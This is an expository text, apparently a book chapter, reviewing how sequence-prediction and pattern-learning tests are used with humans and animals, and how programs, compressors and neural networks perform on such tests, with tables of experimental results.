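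Restle and Brown used the errors to choose between two theories. In one, people learn a chain in which each button press triggers the next. In the other, they learn a rule built from smaller rules. This sequence illustrates the difference:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The rule "press 1 and 2, do that again, then move the whole pattern up by one button" produces the sequence 1 2 1 2 2 3 2 3. If people learned the sequence as a chain, linking each press to the next, they would make errors after every 2 (at places 3, 5, 6 and 8), because 2 is followed once by 1, once by 2 and twice by 3. If they learned the rule, they would make most errors at place 5, where the second half begins, and few at places 6 and 8.

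People's errors followed the second pattern. Performance dropped exactly at the boundaries between the larger groups, according to *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021). Restle and Brown concluded that people had learned the series of ten presses as a hierarchy of rules, such as repeating, shifting or mirroring a group.

An examiner can therefore learn more from where an error occurs than from the total number of errors. Someone who presses 1 at place 5 has already found the alternation. This error is reasonable the first time through the sequence, since continuing the alternation is the simplest guess. If the error persists after the sequence has repeated several times, the person probably knows the parts of the rule but not how they fit together.

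### Learning measured by reaction time

People can also show that they have learned a sequence without predicting anything. In the serial reaction time task, which Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced in 1987, an asterisk appears in one of four places on a screen, and the participant presses the matching button. Half a second later the next asterisk appears. *Generalized lessons about sequence learning* (Schwarb and Schumacher, 2012) reviews the experiments that followed.

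In the first experiment, one group saw the asterisk follow the sequence 4-2-3-1-3-2-4-3-2-1, which appeared ten times in each of eight blocks. A second group saw it in random positions, but never in the same position twice in a row. The sequence group became faster and more accurate than the random group. Eleven of the twelve people in the sequence group said they had noticed a sequence.

In a later experiment, Nissen and Bullemer tested patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. The patients didn't notice the sequence, but their responses showed that they had learned it. A step-by-step test that records only deliberate guesses might miss such learning. *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction* mentions a similar effect with number series, where people's pupils respond to changes in frequency even when they aren't aware of any regularity.

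Faster responses don't prove that someone has learned the whole sequence. The next table shows how often a person could guess the next position in Nissen and Bullemer's sequence with different kinds of knowledge:

| What the person knows | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Which position is most common | 30% |
| What usually follows each position | 50% |
| What usually follows each pair of positions | 90% |
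| The whole sequence | 100% |

In the random group, even the best guesser would be right only a third of the time, so someone who had learned only which position usually follows each one would have an advantage over that group. For this reason, Jonathan Reed and Peder Johnson argued in 1994 that many experiments might have measured knowledge of simple frequencies.

Reed and Johnson used sequences in which the next position depends on the previous two. An example is 2-1-3-2-3-1, where each position is followed equally often by each of the other two. After training people on one such sequence, the experimenter switches to another with the same simple frequencies. If people slow down, they must have learned more than the frequencies. Reed and Johnson found that people learned these sequences, and the switch is now the standard way to measure learning in this task. With long practice, people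 become sensitive to as many as three preceding positions.

Distraction impairs the learning of some sequences more than others. Asher Cohen and colleagues had people do the task while counting tones. People still learned 1-4-3-5-2, where each position has only one successor, and 1-2-3-2-4-3, where two of the four positions do. They didn't learn 2-1-3-2-3-1, where every position has two successors, although they could learn it without the tones. The sequences are five or six items long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Testing people in a noisy room may lower their scores mainly on sequences where they must remember more than one symbol to predict the next.

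### Patterns in random series

People's expectations about coin tosses rise and fall with the last few results, even though the tosses have no pattern to learn. *Human Inferences about Sequences* (Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene, 2016) explains several such findings with a single model. The model estimates transition probabilities, meaning the probability of each symbol given the one before it, and gives observations less weight as they get older.

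The researchers fitted the model to measurements of an electrical brain signal that grows when something unexpected happens, recorded while participants listened to random series of two sounds. In the best fit, an observation loses half its weight after about 11 further sounds, so one made 50 sounds ago has about 4 per cent of the weight of the latest. This model accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the signal. A version that tracked only how often each sound occurred accounted for 66 per cent, and one that tracked only how often the sound changed accounted for 35 per cent. *Brain signatures of a multiscale process of sequence learning in humans* describes an experiment that varied the frequency of the sounds and the frequency of changes separately. There too, transition probabilities best predicted brain responses about 250 and 500 milliseconds after a sound.

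The model explains why people form stronger expectations from repetition than from alternation. In XXXXXXX, X has been followed by X six times. In XYXYXYX, X has been followed by Y only three times, because the other three transitions start from Y. If every transition probability is equally plausible at the start and nothing is forgotten, the model gives the pattern a 7/8 probability of continuing in the first case and 4/5 in the second. In an experiment with random series, people responded more slowly when a symbol broke either kind of pattern, and the delay grew faster with the length of a repetition than with that of an alternation.

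The same difference affects what people consider random. A fair coin changes sides after half the tosses on average, but people who rated series of 21 symbols judged those with slightly more changes to be the most random. The model gives the same result because alternations create weaker expectations, which make the next symbol seem harder to predict.

An older measure, from Psotka's *Simplicity, symmetry, and syntely* (1975), also predicted what people expected to come next in short binary sequences. It calculates how strongly the earlier parts of a sequence suggest that the run at the end will continue. In 00100, for example, the first run of two 0s was followed by a 1, which suggests that the final run will be too.

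### Matching probabilities

When a sequence is random but one of its two symbols is more common, always choosing that symbol is the best way to predict it. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, tested whether people do this. Participants guessed which of two lightning rods the next bolt would strike. In each block they watched 200 strikes and then predicted another 200. Each rod's chance of being struck was fixed within a block but ranged from 5 to 95 per cent between blocks.

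People chose the likelier rod more often than it was struck, but not every time. If one rod gets 70 per cent of the strikes, someone who always chooses it will be right about 140 times out of 200. Someone who matches the probability, by choosing that rod at random 70 per cent of the time, will be right about 116 times.

Their guesses also leaned towards whichever rod had just been struck, most strongly when the two rods were about equally likely to be struck. Earlier strikes could push guesses towards the other rod. More experience didn't seem to help, because people mostly behaved the same way in the first and second halves of the 200 predictions. Solomonoff induction would gradually settle on the true probability in such a series.

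Researchers disagree about why people rely too much on recent events. One explanation is that people expect the world to change. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues propose instead that precise beliefs take mental effort, so people let old observations fade even when nothing has changed. Their model of this effort reproduced the effects of both recent and more distant strikes. Assuring people that the probabilities are fixed might improve their guesses if the first explanation is right, but would help much less if the second is.

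Someone who matches may have learned that one rod gets 70 per cent of the strikes but still be trying to guess when the other 30 per cent will come. The participants weren't told how the strikes were determined, and most sequence tests do have a rule to find. If the examiner asks for probabilities instead of guesses, the person can answer "70 per cent", which is the best answer under log loss. The examiner would still need to check that people can report such probabilities accurately.

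### Mental compression

Transition probabilities can't explain how people learn the nested rules in Restle and Brown's sequences. Planton and colleagues propose that people also compress sequences in an internal language. For sequences of two symbols, the language needs only two basic instructions, "stay" and "change", and a way to repeat them, singly or in groups. AAAA is "stay" four times, and ABAB is a repeated "change". Repetitions can also be nested. AABAAB is AAB twice, and AAB itself contains a repeated A.

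Each instruction adds a fixed amount to a description's complexity, and each repetition adds the number of digits needed to write the number of repeats. The complexity of a sequence is that of its simplest description. AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB have the same complexity, although the second is twice as long. A computer can find the simplest description of any sequence because the language isn't a universal machine.

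To test the theory, the researchers played people the same short sequence of high and low tones many times and occasionally replaced one tone with the other. Participants pressed a key when they noticed a wrong tone. To notice it, they had to know which tone should come next, though they didn't have to predict anything aloud. The table gives the results for sequences of four lengths. The last column shows how much one extra unit of complexity worsened a combined score for speed and accuracy, after allowing for transition probabilities.

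| Tones in the sequence | Sequences tested | Correlation of complexity with difficulty | Effect of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 0.98 | 52 ms |
| 12 | 12 | 0.63 | 24 ms |
| 8 | 35 | 0.62 | 11 ms |
| 6 | 31 | no clear link | 1 ms |

Four of the 16-tone sequences had the same low complexity: pure alternation, and alternating groups of two, four or eight identical tones. People did about equally well on all four. On the most complex sequence, they noticed only 41 per cent of the wrong tones.

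Complexity made no clear difference with six tones, probably because people can remember six tones without compressing them. With six or eight tones, transition probabilities had a strong effect of their own, since people noticed a wrong tone more easily when it produced a rare transition. With 16 tones, this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for complexity, but it returned when they left out errors that produced a transition the sequence never contained. People seem to use both kinds of information, and to rely more on compression when a sequence is too long to remember symbol by symbol.

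The same result appeared with pictures instead of tones. People found twelve eight-item sequences harder to follow by eye than by ear, but mostly the same sequences were difficult in both cases. An earlier version of the language, which described sequences of positions on an octagon, also predicted how accurately educated adults, young children and Amazonian villagers without schooling continued sequences.

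### Comparing measures of complexity

Planton and colleagues compared their measure with six others on 77 sequences of 6, 8 or 12 tones, accounting for transition probabilities. The table shows how far each measure fell behind the best one on a standard scale of fit. A gap of 9 means the better measure is about 90 times as likely as the other to be the best.

| Measure | What determines complexity | Gap |
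|---|---|---|
| Mental language, runs kept whole | Cheapest description that never splits a run of equal tones | 0 |
| Mental language | Cheapest description | 9 |
| Subsymmetries | Number of symmetrical stretches | 52 |
| Change complexity | Amount of change within stretches of every length | 57 |
| Algorithmic complexity | How rarely small Turing machines print the sequence | 60 |
| Entropy | How unpredictable pairs of tones are | 62 |
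| Chunk complexity | Number and length of runs | 65 |
| Lempel-Ziv | Number of new pieces that a compression program finds | 68 |

Algorithmic complexity is the closest of these to the theory behind inductive inference tests, because it estimates Kolmogorov complexity from the output of many small machines. It failed mainly because its values rise so steeply with length, from 14–16 for sequences of six tones to 31–35 for sequences of twelve. People found AAAAAABBBBBB about as easy as ABAAAB, and the longer sequence is simpler in the mental language. This may be a fault of the small machines more than of Kolmogorov complexity itself, which hardly rises when a program only has to repeat an instruction more often.

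The Lempel-Ziv measure comes from a method for compressing computer files. It rates AABBAABBAABBAABB as the least compressible sequence in the experiments, though people learn it easily. The method builds up a list of pieces and has no way to represent an instruction to repeat.

The winning measure did better because people don't always find the simplest description. The simplest description of ABBAAB is AB, BA, AB, but it splits the double B and the double A, which people hear as units. If the description has to keep these runs whole, the complexity rises from 5 to 9. The simplest description of ABBAABABBAAB also splits runs, and people rated this sequence as more complex and did worse on it than the original measure predicted. A sequence with a short program can therefore be hard for people when the program divides it where they wouldn't.

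The mental language's lead over the other measures is less certain than the table suggests. Planton and colleagues chose the sequences of 12 and 16 tones themselves, and a different choice might favour another measure. They reduced this risk by testing every suitable sequence of six and eight tones, where their measure also came first. When they averaged people's results on sequences of all four lengths, difficulty correlated at 0.82 with the mental language and at 0.81 with change complexity.

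The best measure also depends on the task. When participants rated how complex the 12-tone sequences sounded, the number of symmetries had a correlation of −0.85 with their ratings, while the measure based on the mental language had a correlation of only 0.61. Asking people how hard a sequence seems is therefore a poor substitute for testing them on it.

### Rating difficulty for human examinees

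Program length alone can be a poor measure of how hard an item is for people. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list other sources of difficulty that researchers have studied, including working memory load and the number of elements a solver has to combine or recall. The examiner can reduce the memory load by keeping earlier symbols on the screen, so that people can look for the rule without memorising the sequence. If each symbol disappears, a long block may be difficult only because people forget its beginning.

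*Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* builds human mental limits into its measure of complexity. For number sequences, it starts with a language of terms that a person might use to describe patterns, then adds rules for calculating with these terms and limits that represent the person's mental resources. A sequence with a short rule therefore doesn't count as simple if a person couldn't do the calculation in their head.

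Such a measure suits a test that compares people with one another. In a test that also includes non-human examinees, it has the same problem as any reference machine. The items it rates as easy are easy for people, but an examinee with a larger memory or different habits of grouping may find other items easy.

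## Testing animals with sequences

An examiner can't ask a rat to guess the next symbol, so has to infer what it expects from its behaviour, such as how fast it runs to food or which lever it presses. This behaviour depends on hunger, eyesight and earlier training as well as on learning.

### Running speed before food

In *Serial pattern learning by rats*, Hulse and Dorsky (1979) used amounts of food as symbols. A hungry rat ran down a short alley several times in a row and found a different number of food pellets at the end of each run. Rats run faster when they expect more food, so a rat that slows down before reaching an empty food cup has predicted that the cup would be empty.

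In a 1977 experiment, which Fountain (2008), in *Pattern Structure and Rule Induction in Sequential Learning*, reviews, Hulse and Dorsky compared three series:

| Pellets on each run | Change from one run to the next |
|---|---|
| 14, 7, 3, 1, 0 | always fewer |
| 14, 5, 5, 1, 0 | fewer, same, fewer, fewer |
| 14, 1, 3, 7, 0 | fewer, more, more, fewer |

Rats learned the first series fastest and the third most slowly. Hulse and Dorsky concluded that the rats were sensitive to the rule behind the amounts.

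The 1979 experiment tested whether rats could apply a rule to new amounts. For ten days, 12 rats ran for series that always decreased, such as 10, 5, 3, while 12 others got the amounts in haphazard order. Half of each group then learned 16, 9, 3, 1, 0, and the other half learned 16, 1, 3, 9, 0. Practice with decreasing series helped rats learn the new decreasing series but made them worse at the disordered one, where they hardly slowed down before the final 0.

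Running speed is a rough measure of expectation. The rats in the haphazard group also slowed a little from run to run, although the order of the amounts gave them no reason to. Rats ran equally fast for 16 pellets and for 9, perhaps because they couldn't run any faster. Hulse and Dorsky kept their rats hungry, at 85 per cent of normal weight, and a better-fed rat might run slowly whatever it expected.

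The sizes of the rewards can also matter more than their order. John Capaldi and a colleague found that rats learned 1, 29, 0 better than 20, 10, 0, although only the second series always decreases. Capaldi argued that rats simply learn which amount follows which, and that they confuse similar amounts.

This theory can explain a result that seems to require rats to learn a rule. Rats that had learned 14, 7, 3, 1 predicted an added 0 better than rats that had learned 14, 3, 7, 1. The 0 comes after 1 pellet in both series, and the amount most similar to 1 is 3. In the first series 3 pellets are followed by 1, but in the second they are followed by 7. A rat that partly confuses 1 with 3 will therefore expect little food after the first series and a lot after the second. A computer model that used only links between consecutive amounts and confusion between similar ones reproduced the main runway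 results. Fountain concludes that those results don't prove that rats learn rules.

An organism without a brain can slow down when a regular event is due. In 2008, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed the slime mould *Physarum*, a giant single cell that creeps over surfaces, to three spells of cool, dry air at regular intervals, and it slowed down each time. When conditions then stayed favourable, it slowed down again at about the time the next spell was due. Saigusa and colleagues explained this with a model of internal oscillations that synchronise with the spells. Such oscillations are enough to continue a steady beat, but the experiment doesn't show that slime mould could learn a repeating block such as 011.

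### Levers and broken rules

Fountain's laboratory built a test much closer to guessing a sequence symbol by symbol. A rat sits in an eight-sided box with a lever on each wall, numbered clockwise from 1 to 8. At each step it chooses one lever, so a random guesser would be right one time in eight. A correct press earns a pulse of rewarding brain stimulation. After a wrong press, all the levers except the correct one withdraw, and the rat has to press that one to continue. The rat makes a guess and learns the right answer at every step, without instructions.

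One of the sequences was 123-234-345-456-567-678-781-818, where the dashes are short pauses. Within each group, the correct lever moves one place clockwise, except at the last press, where this rule gives 2 but the correct lever is 8. In one experiment, rats received MK-801, a drug that blocks a type of brain receptor involved in learning. They learned the presses that followed the rule almost normally, but after seven days they still showed no sign of learning the exception and kept pressing 2. In other sequences with exceptions, the most common mistake of undrugged rats was also to press the lever that fit the rule.

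These errors are good evidence for a rule. Each time through the sequence, 8 comes after 1 twice and 2 comes after 1 only once, so a rat that pressed whatever usually came after 1 would have got the last press right. But one of those 8s comes after a pause, so the rat may have treated it differently. The distance between levers can't explain the errors, since 2 and 8 are both next to 1, but momentum from moving clockwise might have contributed.

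Rats, like people, also made errors at the boundaries between parts of a rule. In a sequence of 30 presses built from nested rules, they erred most at the start of each half, less at the start of each smaller group, and least within the groups. Swapping two groups broke the larger pattern and made the sequence harder to learn.

Another experiment alternated lever 8 with the presses of a second sequence. For some rats the second sequence was 123 234 345 456 567, and for others it was 153 236 345 426 547. The first, ordered version was easier, even in the middle group, 345, which is the same in both. Since an 8 comes before every press of the second sequence, the lever just before doesn't help predict that press in either version. But a rat that remembers one press further back also has an advantage in the ordered version. After 3 and then 8, the correct lever is 4 two times out of three in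 the ordered version, and one time out of three in the other. So this experiment is weaker evidence for rules than the errors at exceptions.

The computer model that explained the runway results couldn't learn these lever sequences, because it predicts each item only from the one before. Fountain thinks rats learn both rules and links between items at the same time.

### Reaction time to a predictable target

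Guinea baboons at a research station in southern France can enter test booths whenever they like. In a version of the serial reaction time task, a baboon touches a red circle that moves around a screen, and gets a little wheat after completing each sequence. The baboon can complete every sequence without predicting anything, so the examiner measures how much faster it reaches predictable positions than unpredictable ones.

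Ordonez Magro, Pinto Arata and colleagues (2025), in *The Lifetime of Sequential Memory Traces in the Absence of Language*, gave baboons the same sequence of three positions (such as 5-2-4) 1,000 times, with zero, one, three or six random sequences between repetitions. The first position was unpredictable, but the baboons could use it to predict the second and third. They became faster at the second position than at the first, and faster still at the third. They learned even with six random sequences in between, although the difference in speed then took more than 300 repetitions to appear.

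Some arm movements take longer than others, and this difference could be mistaken for learning. The researchers therefore used timings from random sequences to find four triplets whose two movements take about equally long. Motivation is harder to control. The results include only the 12 of 25 baboons that completed every condition, and these may have been keener or better at the task than the rest.

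Rey, Minier and colleagues (2019), in *Regularity extraction across species*, gave baboons and people the same task. Both learned in a similar way which positions tended to occur together, but only people learned the larger structure of the sequence. Tosatto, Fagot and Rey (2023), in *The Dynamics of Chunking in Humans (Homo sapiens) and Guinea baboons*, had people repeat a nine-position sequence more than a thousand times, as baboons had done. According to Ordonez Magro and colleagues, such comparisons show that both species gradually group positions, and that people do so faster, probably because they can put the sequence into words.

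### Surprise at a violation

An examiner can also repeat a sequence until an animal stops paying attention, then change the sequence. If the animal looks up or turns towards the loudspeaker, it has noticed a difference. This method needs no rewards and little training, but a lack of response is hard to interpret, because the animal may notice the change and not care. An animal that does respond may also be responding to an unusual sound instead of a change in order.

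Scrambling a sequence can test whether an animal uses its order. Watanabe and Tsuji (2026), in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, describe an experiment in which budgerigars detected sounds inserted in the wrong place in more than six minutes of natural song. When the experimenters scrambled the rest of the song, detection fell to chance, so the birds must have been using the order of the sounds. Canaries and zebra finches didn't detect the misplaced sounds even in the unscrambled song.

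### The theory of fading traces

In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) argue that animals don't store the order of arbitrary stimuli. In their theory, each stimulus leaves a memory trace with a strength m between 0 and 1. m grows at the rate r_up × (1 − m) while the stimulus is present and shrinks at the rate r_down × m while it is absent. The animal's decision depends only on how strong the traces are when it has to respond.

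For example, suppose that each time a stimulus appears, its trace covers 80 per cent of the remaining distance to 1, while the trace of an absent stimulus loses half its strength. After two stimuli the traces are as follows:

| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

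The theory predicts that sequences with similar traces are hard to tell apart. An animal that has to respond only to AB should therefore have most trouble with BB and least with AA, and experiments with dogs and pigeons found the same ranking. An animal that has to predict the repeating block 011 must make the hardest of these distinctions, AB from BB (with A as 0 and B as 1), because after 0, 1 the next symbol is 1, and after 1, 1 it is 0.

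Ghirlanda and colleagues collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. On the 68 datasets detailed enough to test the model, its predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average. The model also explained some odd results, such as those from zebra finches that had learned to respond to ABA but not to BAA. The finches later responded to BABA but not to BBAA. Each new sequence ends with one the finches had been trained on, and the trace of the extra B at the start has either faded or been renewed by the later B.

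The good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the researchers adjusted up to five parameters for each dataset. Watanabe and Tsuji also object that the researchers didn't compare the model with rival explanations, such as the animals learning rules or positions.

Fading memory traces could help an animal reproduce a sequence. In 2018, Xinjian Jiang and colleagues trained macaques to watch a series of positions light up on a screen and then touch them in reverse order. After long training, the monkeys could do this with longer series and new layouts. Preschool children learned the rule much faster. Later positions leave fresher traces, so a monkey could in principle succeed by touching the position with the strongest trace first, then the next strongest, and so on. To repeat the original order this way, it would have to start with the weakest trace, which is the easiest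 to lose.

The results of *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar* fit this explanation. Fourteen baboons watched the first half of a series of positions, then touched each position in the second half as it appeared. Their reaction times showed that they learned to expect a second half that mirrored the first, but not one that repeated it.

### Tests on great apes

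In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested four bonobos because no one had tested the theory on apes. The screen showed one colour for a second and then, after a short gap, the same colour or a different one. The bonobo had to press the left button after blue then yellow, and the right button after any other combination (the colours were swapped for two of the bonobos). None learned to tell blue then yellow from yellow then blue in at least 2,300 trials. Five students learned the same task, with squares on a screen, almost immediately.

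The mix of sequences makes these results harder to interpret. Each block of 18 trials had nine AB sequences and three each of BA, AA and BB. An examinee that ignores the first colour and presses left whenever the second is B gets 15 of the 18 right, or 83 per cent. The students' test ended when they got 80 per cent of the last 20 trials right, so a student could pass without using the order of the colours.

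The bonobos' third test, designed to check the trace model directly, was uninformative because they responded the same way to all the test sequences.

*Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) suggests that animals fail partly because they have no cue to treat the stimuli as a sequence. The bonobos, for instance, had just practised responding to single colours. Reindl and colleagues designed a task in which the order has a physical effect. An experimenter drops two items into an upright tube. If a ball of paper goes in first, it blocks the tube and stops the reward from falling through. With any other sequence, the examinee can't get a reward from the tube, so it does better to choose a smaller reward in another box.

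In one version, the experimenter turned the tube over and the reward fell out. In the other, the reward came from a separate box, so the link between the sequence and the reward was arbitrary. The average scores of people on 12 test trials were:

| Examinees | Reward from the tube | Reward from a separate box |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 81% | 69% |
| Children aged 3 to 11 | 78% | 52% |

Children given the arbitrary version didn't catch up with those given the other version until age 11. These results support the claim that a task's meaning affects scores, at least for people.

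The evidence from apes is much weaker. One chimpanzee passed the tube test after 324 trials, but none completed the test in the arbitrary version, so Reindl and colleagues couldn't compare the two versions. They contrast the 324 trials with the bonobos' 2,300 or more. But the chimpanzee had already learned from its training which contents of the tube meant a reward, and its test differed from the bonobos' in many other ways. Reindl and colleagues say they haven't refuted the theory and a large gap between chimpanzees and people remains.

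Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, reply that the theory predicts the apes' and monkeys' difficulties. A single success doesn't contradict the theory either, because fading traces are often enough to tell two sequences apart. They add that people reached the criterion much faster than the chimpanzee. But only 3 of 39 adults and 14 of 114 children reached it in the 12 trials with the tube, so the experiment doesn't show how many trials most people would need.

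### Budgerigars by ear and by eye

Budgerigars may be an exception to the theory. In an earlier experiment, they learned to distinguish sound sequences with the pattern XYX from those with the pattern XXY. Five of six birds then immediately did the same with four new sounds. Watanabe and Tsuji point out that Ghirlanda and colleagues left the test with new sounds out of their analysis, and that it is unclear whether fading traces can explain the result.

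Watanabe and Tsuji repeated the task with pictures. Two of four budgerigars failed the basic training after more than 10,000 trials. A third failed the next stage of training, and the fourth completed it but couldn't apply the pattern to new pictures. Eight of ten people learned the task, in 28.5 trials on average, and then made no mistakes with new pictures. Budgerigars learn new calls throughout their lives, so they may have an ability to learn patterns that works only or mainly with sounds. Four birds are too few to confirm this, but an examiner who had used only pictures would have badly underestimated the species.

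Test results for other species may depend less on which sense the examiner uses. Milne, Petkov and Wilson tested monkeys and people on rule-based sequences of sounds and of pictures and found similar responses to both kinds, with only subtle differences between the species.

### Why trials to criterion can't simply be compared

Ghirlanda and colleagues report large differences in how many trials animals and people need:

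| Sequences | Animals: trials per sequence | People: trials per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Syllables of finch song | finches: 300–800 to reach 80–90% | 6–8 to reach 90–98% |
| Tones | macaques: 400 to reach 70% | 30 to reach 90% |
| Two coloured lights | pigeons: 1,000 to reach 85% | 25 to reach over 95% |

Sensory differences are unlikely to explain these gaps. Pigeons see colours better than people do, the people had never heard the finch syllables, and macaques can distinguish tones that differ by a tenth as much as those in the experiment. Animals also get hundreds or thousands of practice trials with the equipment, and the table leaves these trials out.

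This practice may not make the comparison fairer, because it can teach an animal to attend to the wrong thing. People arrive with years of experience of songs, stories and tests, and may suspect at once that the order matters, while an animal's trial count includes the trials it needs to discover what kind of problem it faces. In the study with macaques, the experimenters told people to respond to falling tones, which gave them the answer.

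Trials also differ in their rewards and timing. The bonobos worked for grapes and peanuts and could leave at any time, while the students competed for a $25 gift card. One adolescent chimpanzee in the tube experiment grew frustrated and gradually lost interest. In the experiments that Ghirlanda and colleagues reviewed, each extra second between the end of a sequence and the chance to respond lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

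Comparing sequences within one species avoids many of these problems. In one experiment, pigeons learned to tell BAB from AAA with 95 per cent accuracy in about 300 trials, but made almost no progress in telling BAB from AAB in about 2,000. Eyesight, hunger and experience with the equipment can't easily explain that difference. In their reply on the tube experiment, Lind and colleagues propose testing AB against A, BA and B. These comparisons should get harder in that order for an animal that relies on fading traces, but should be about equally hard for one that remembers the sequence itself. An examiner can look for either pattern in any species, even if one species needs a hundred times as many trials as another.

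## How machines perform on sequence tests

Testing a program requires no food rewards or lever training, and many programs give a probability for each possible next symbol, so an examiner can calculate log loss directly. The main difficulty is prior knowledge. The program's author may have built in the rule, or the training data may have included the whole sequence.

### Programs written for number series

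Many programs have followed Simon and Kotovsky's 1963 letter-series program. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues surveyed about thirty programs that take intelligence tests and found that their makers tended to build in much of the solution. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote one of these programs to show how easily a machine without intelligence can pass.

In *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models*, Claes Strannegård and colleagues describe SeqSolver, a program that predicts the next term in a number series. It tries formulas made of whole numbers, the position in the series, earlier terms and the four arithmetic operations, starting with the shortest. To imitate a person's working memory, it rejects any calculation with a step longer than eight symbols. For 2, 2, 4, 8, 32, it finds "multiply the last two terms" and predicts 256.

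SeqSolver solved every item on two IQ tests that its makers had used while developing it, and 28 of 38 number series on a third test that they hadn't used. This corresponds to an IQ of at least 130. The mathematical packages Maple and Mathematica each solved 9 of the 38, and WolframAlpha solved 12.

Some answers depend on arbitrary choices. For 4, 7, 12, 20, "add the last two terms and 1" gives 33, while "multiply the last difference by 4" gives 32. The formulas have the same length, so SeqSolver breaks the tie by choosing the smaller answer. An examiner who followed the C-test's principle would reject such an item.

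### Compressors used as predictors

General compression methods can also predict sequences. A Lempel-Ziv compressor cuts a sequence into pieces and keeps a list of them, making each new piece the shortest stretch not already on the list. To predict the next symbol, it finds the listed pieces that begin with the current unfinished piece and counts which symbol comes next in them. It learns slowly because each new piece is only one symbol longer than an old one.

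Context tree weighting learns faster. It predicts each symbol from the symbols just before it, called the context, without fixing the context's length in advance. For each context, it counts how often each symbol has followed. If a 1 has followed *a* times out of *n*, it estimates the probability that the next symbol is a 1 as (a + ½)/(n + 1).

For the sequence 01010101..., with contexts of at most one symbol, the method mixes two models. The plain model counts all symbols together, and the split model keeps separate counts for symbols that follow a 0 and symbols that follow a 1. Both start with half the weight. The split model gives the first eight symbols after the opening 0 a probability 70 times as high as the plain model does, so it then has almost 99 per cent of the weight. It gives the next symbol, a 1, a probability of 0.9, while the plain model gives it 0.5 and the mixture gives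 it 0.89.

For longer contexts, the method repeats this choice at every context s:

P(s) = ½ · C(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s)

C(s) is the probability that a single count gives to the symbols seen after s. P(0s) and P(1s) are the probabilities from the two contexts that reach one symbol further back. At the maximum context length, the formula uses only C(s). With contexts of up to 24 symbols, the formula mixes an enormous number of models, but the program updates only 25 contexts after each symbol.

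The method can't count beyond its longest context, which is 24 symbols. In the sequence 010011000111..., where the runs keep getting longer, it eventually gets the end of every run wrong, because it can't tell from the last 24 symbols how long the run has been. Its share of mistakes falls towards zero, but it never stops making them, so it doesn't achieve next-value success.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* compares the method with a search through a list of 11,250 rules. Each predictor saw the first 16 symbols of a binary sequence and had to predict the next 64. These are the average results for 48 hidden rules:

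| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Context tree weighting | 54% |
| Small neural network trained on the 16 symbols | 54% |
| Listed rules that fit, weighted by program length | 65% |
| Listed rules that fit, weighted equally | 75% |

The rule searches had a large advantage because the list contained every hidden rule. Sixteen symbols are also very few for a method that learns by counting. The experiment shows how much a suitable list of rules can help when data are scarce. It does not support favouring short programs, since equal weights did better, though the researchers had chosen the hidden rules for their ambiguity and drawn them equally from four families.

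### How a language model takes the test

The examiner puts the sequence into the prompt, the text that the model reads. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during the test, so anything the model learns about the sequence comes from reading the earlier symbols. Researchers call this in-context learning.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token at every position, so one pass through a sequence can give a whole learning curve. The examiner averages accuracy or log loss over many sequences and plots it against position. On a repeating block of five random letters, for instance, an ideal learner incurs a log loss of about 4.7 bits on each of the first five letters. It loses a few more bits before it assigns high probability to the block repeating, and almost nothing after that.

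Another way is to ask the model in words for the next symbol. The model can then reason before answering, but the examiner needs a separate question for each position and usually gets a guess without probabilities. The two methods can give very different results for the same model.

Training can produce a model that learns to predict each sequence as it reads, if every training sequence comes from a new source. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on artificial languages, with a new language for each sequence. The model can't memorise the languages, so it can lower its log loss only by working out the current language from the symbols so far. The best predictor mixes the languages' predictions, weighting each language by how well it explains those symbols.

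If the sources are random programs, the ideal mixture is a limited version of Solomonoff induction, which a trained network will only approximate. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor whose average log loss is close enough to the ideal still has a finite worst-case guarantee in each environment.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with several kinds of neural network, including transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the networks on 6,000 new sequences from each of three classes:

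| Sequence class | Result |
|---|---|
| Random symbols whose probabilities depend on a context of varying length | The largest transformer and LSTM matched context tree weighting |
| Fifteen tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Outputs of random programs in a language with seven instructions | Larger networks did better, and longer programs were harder to predict |

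The networks' match with context tree weighting is impressive because that method is the best possible predictor for the first class of sequences, given how the researchers generated them. It isn't the best for sequences in general, so the result doesn't show that the networks can learn every computable pattern.

No one can calculate the ideal log loss for the random programs, so the researchers used the lengths of the generating programs, after removing unnecessary instructions, to get an upper limit on it. All the networks did better than this limit. But the limit is loose, because many other programs may print the same sequence, so the networks could still be far from the ideal.

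Training on random programs also helped somewhat with the other two classes. Transformers became slightly more accurate on the fifteen tasks, and LSTMs improved most on the context-based sequences.

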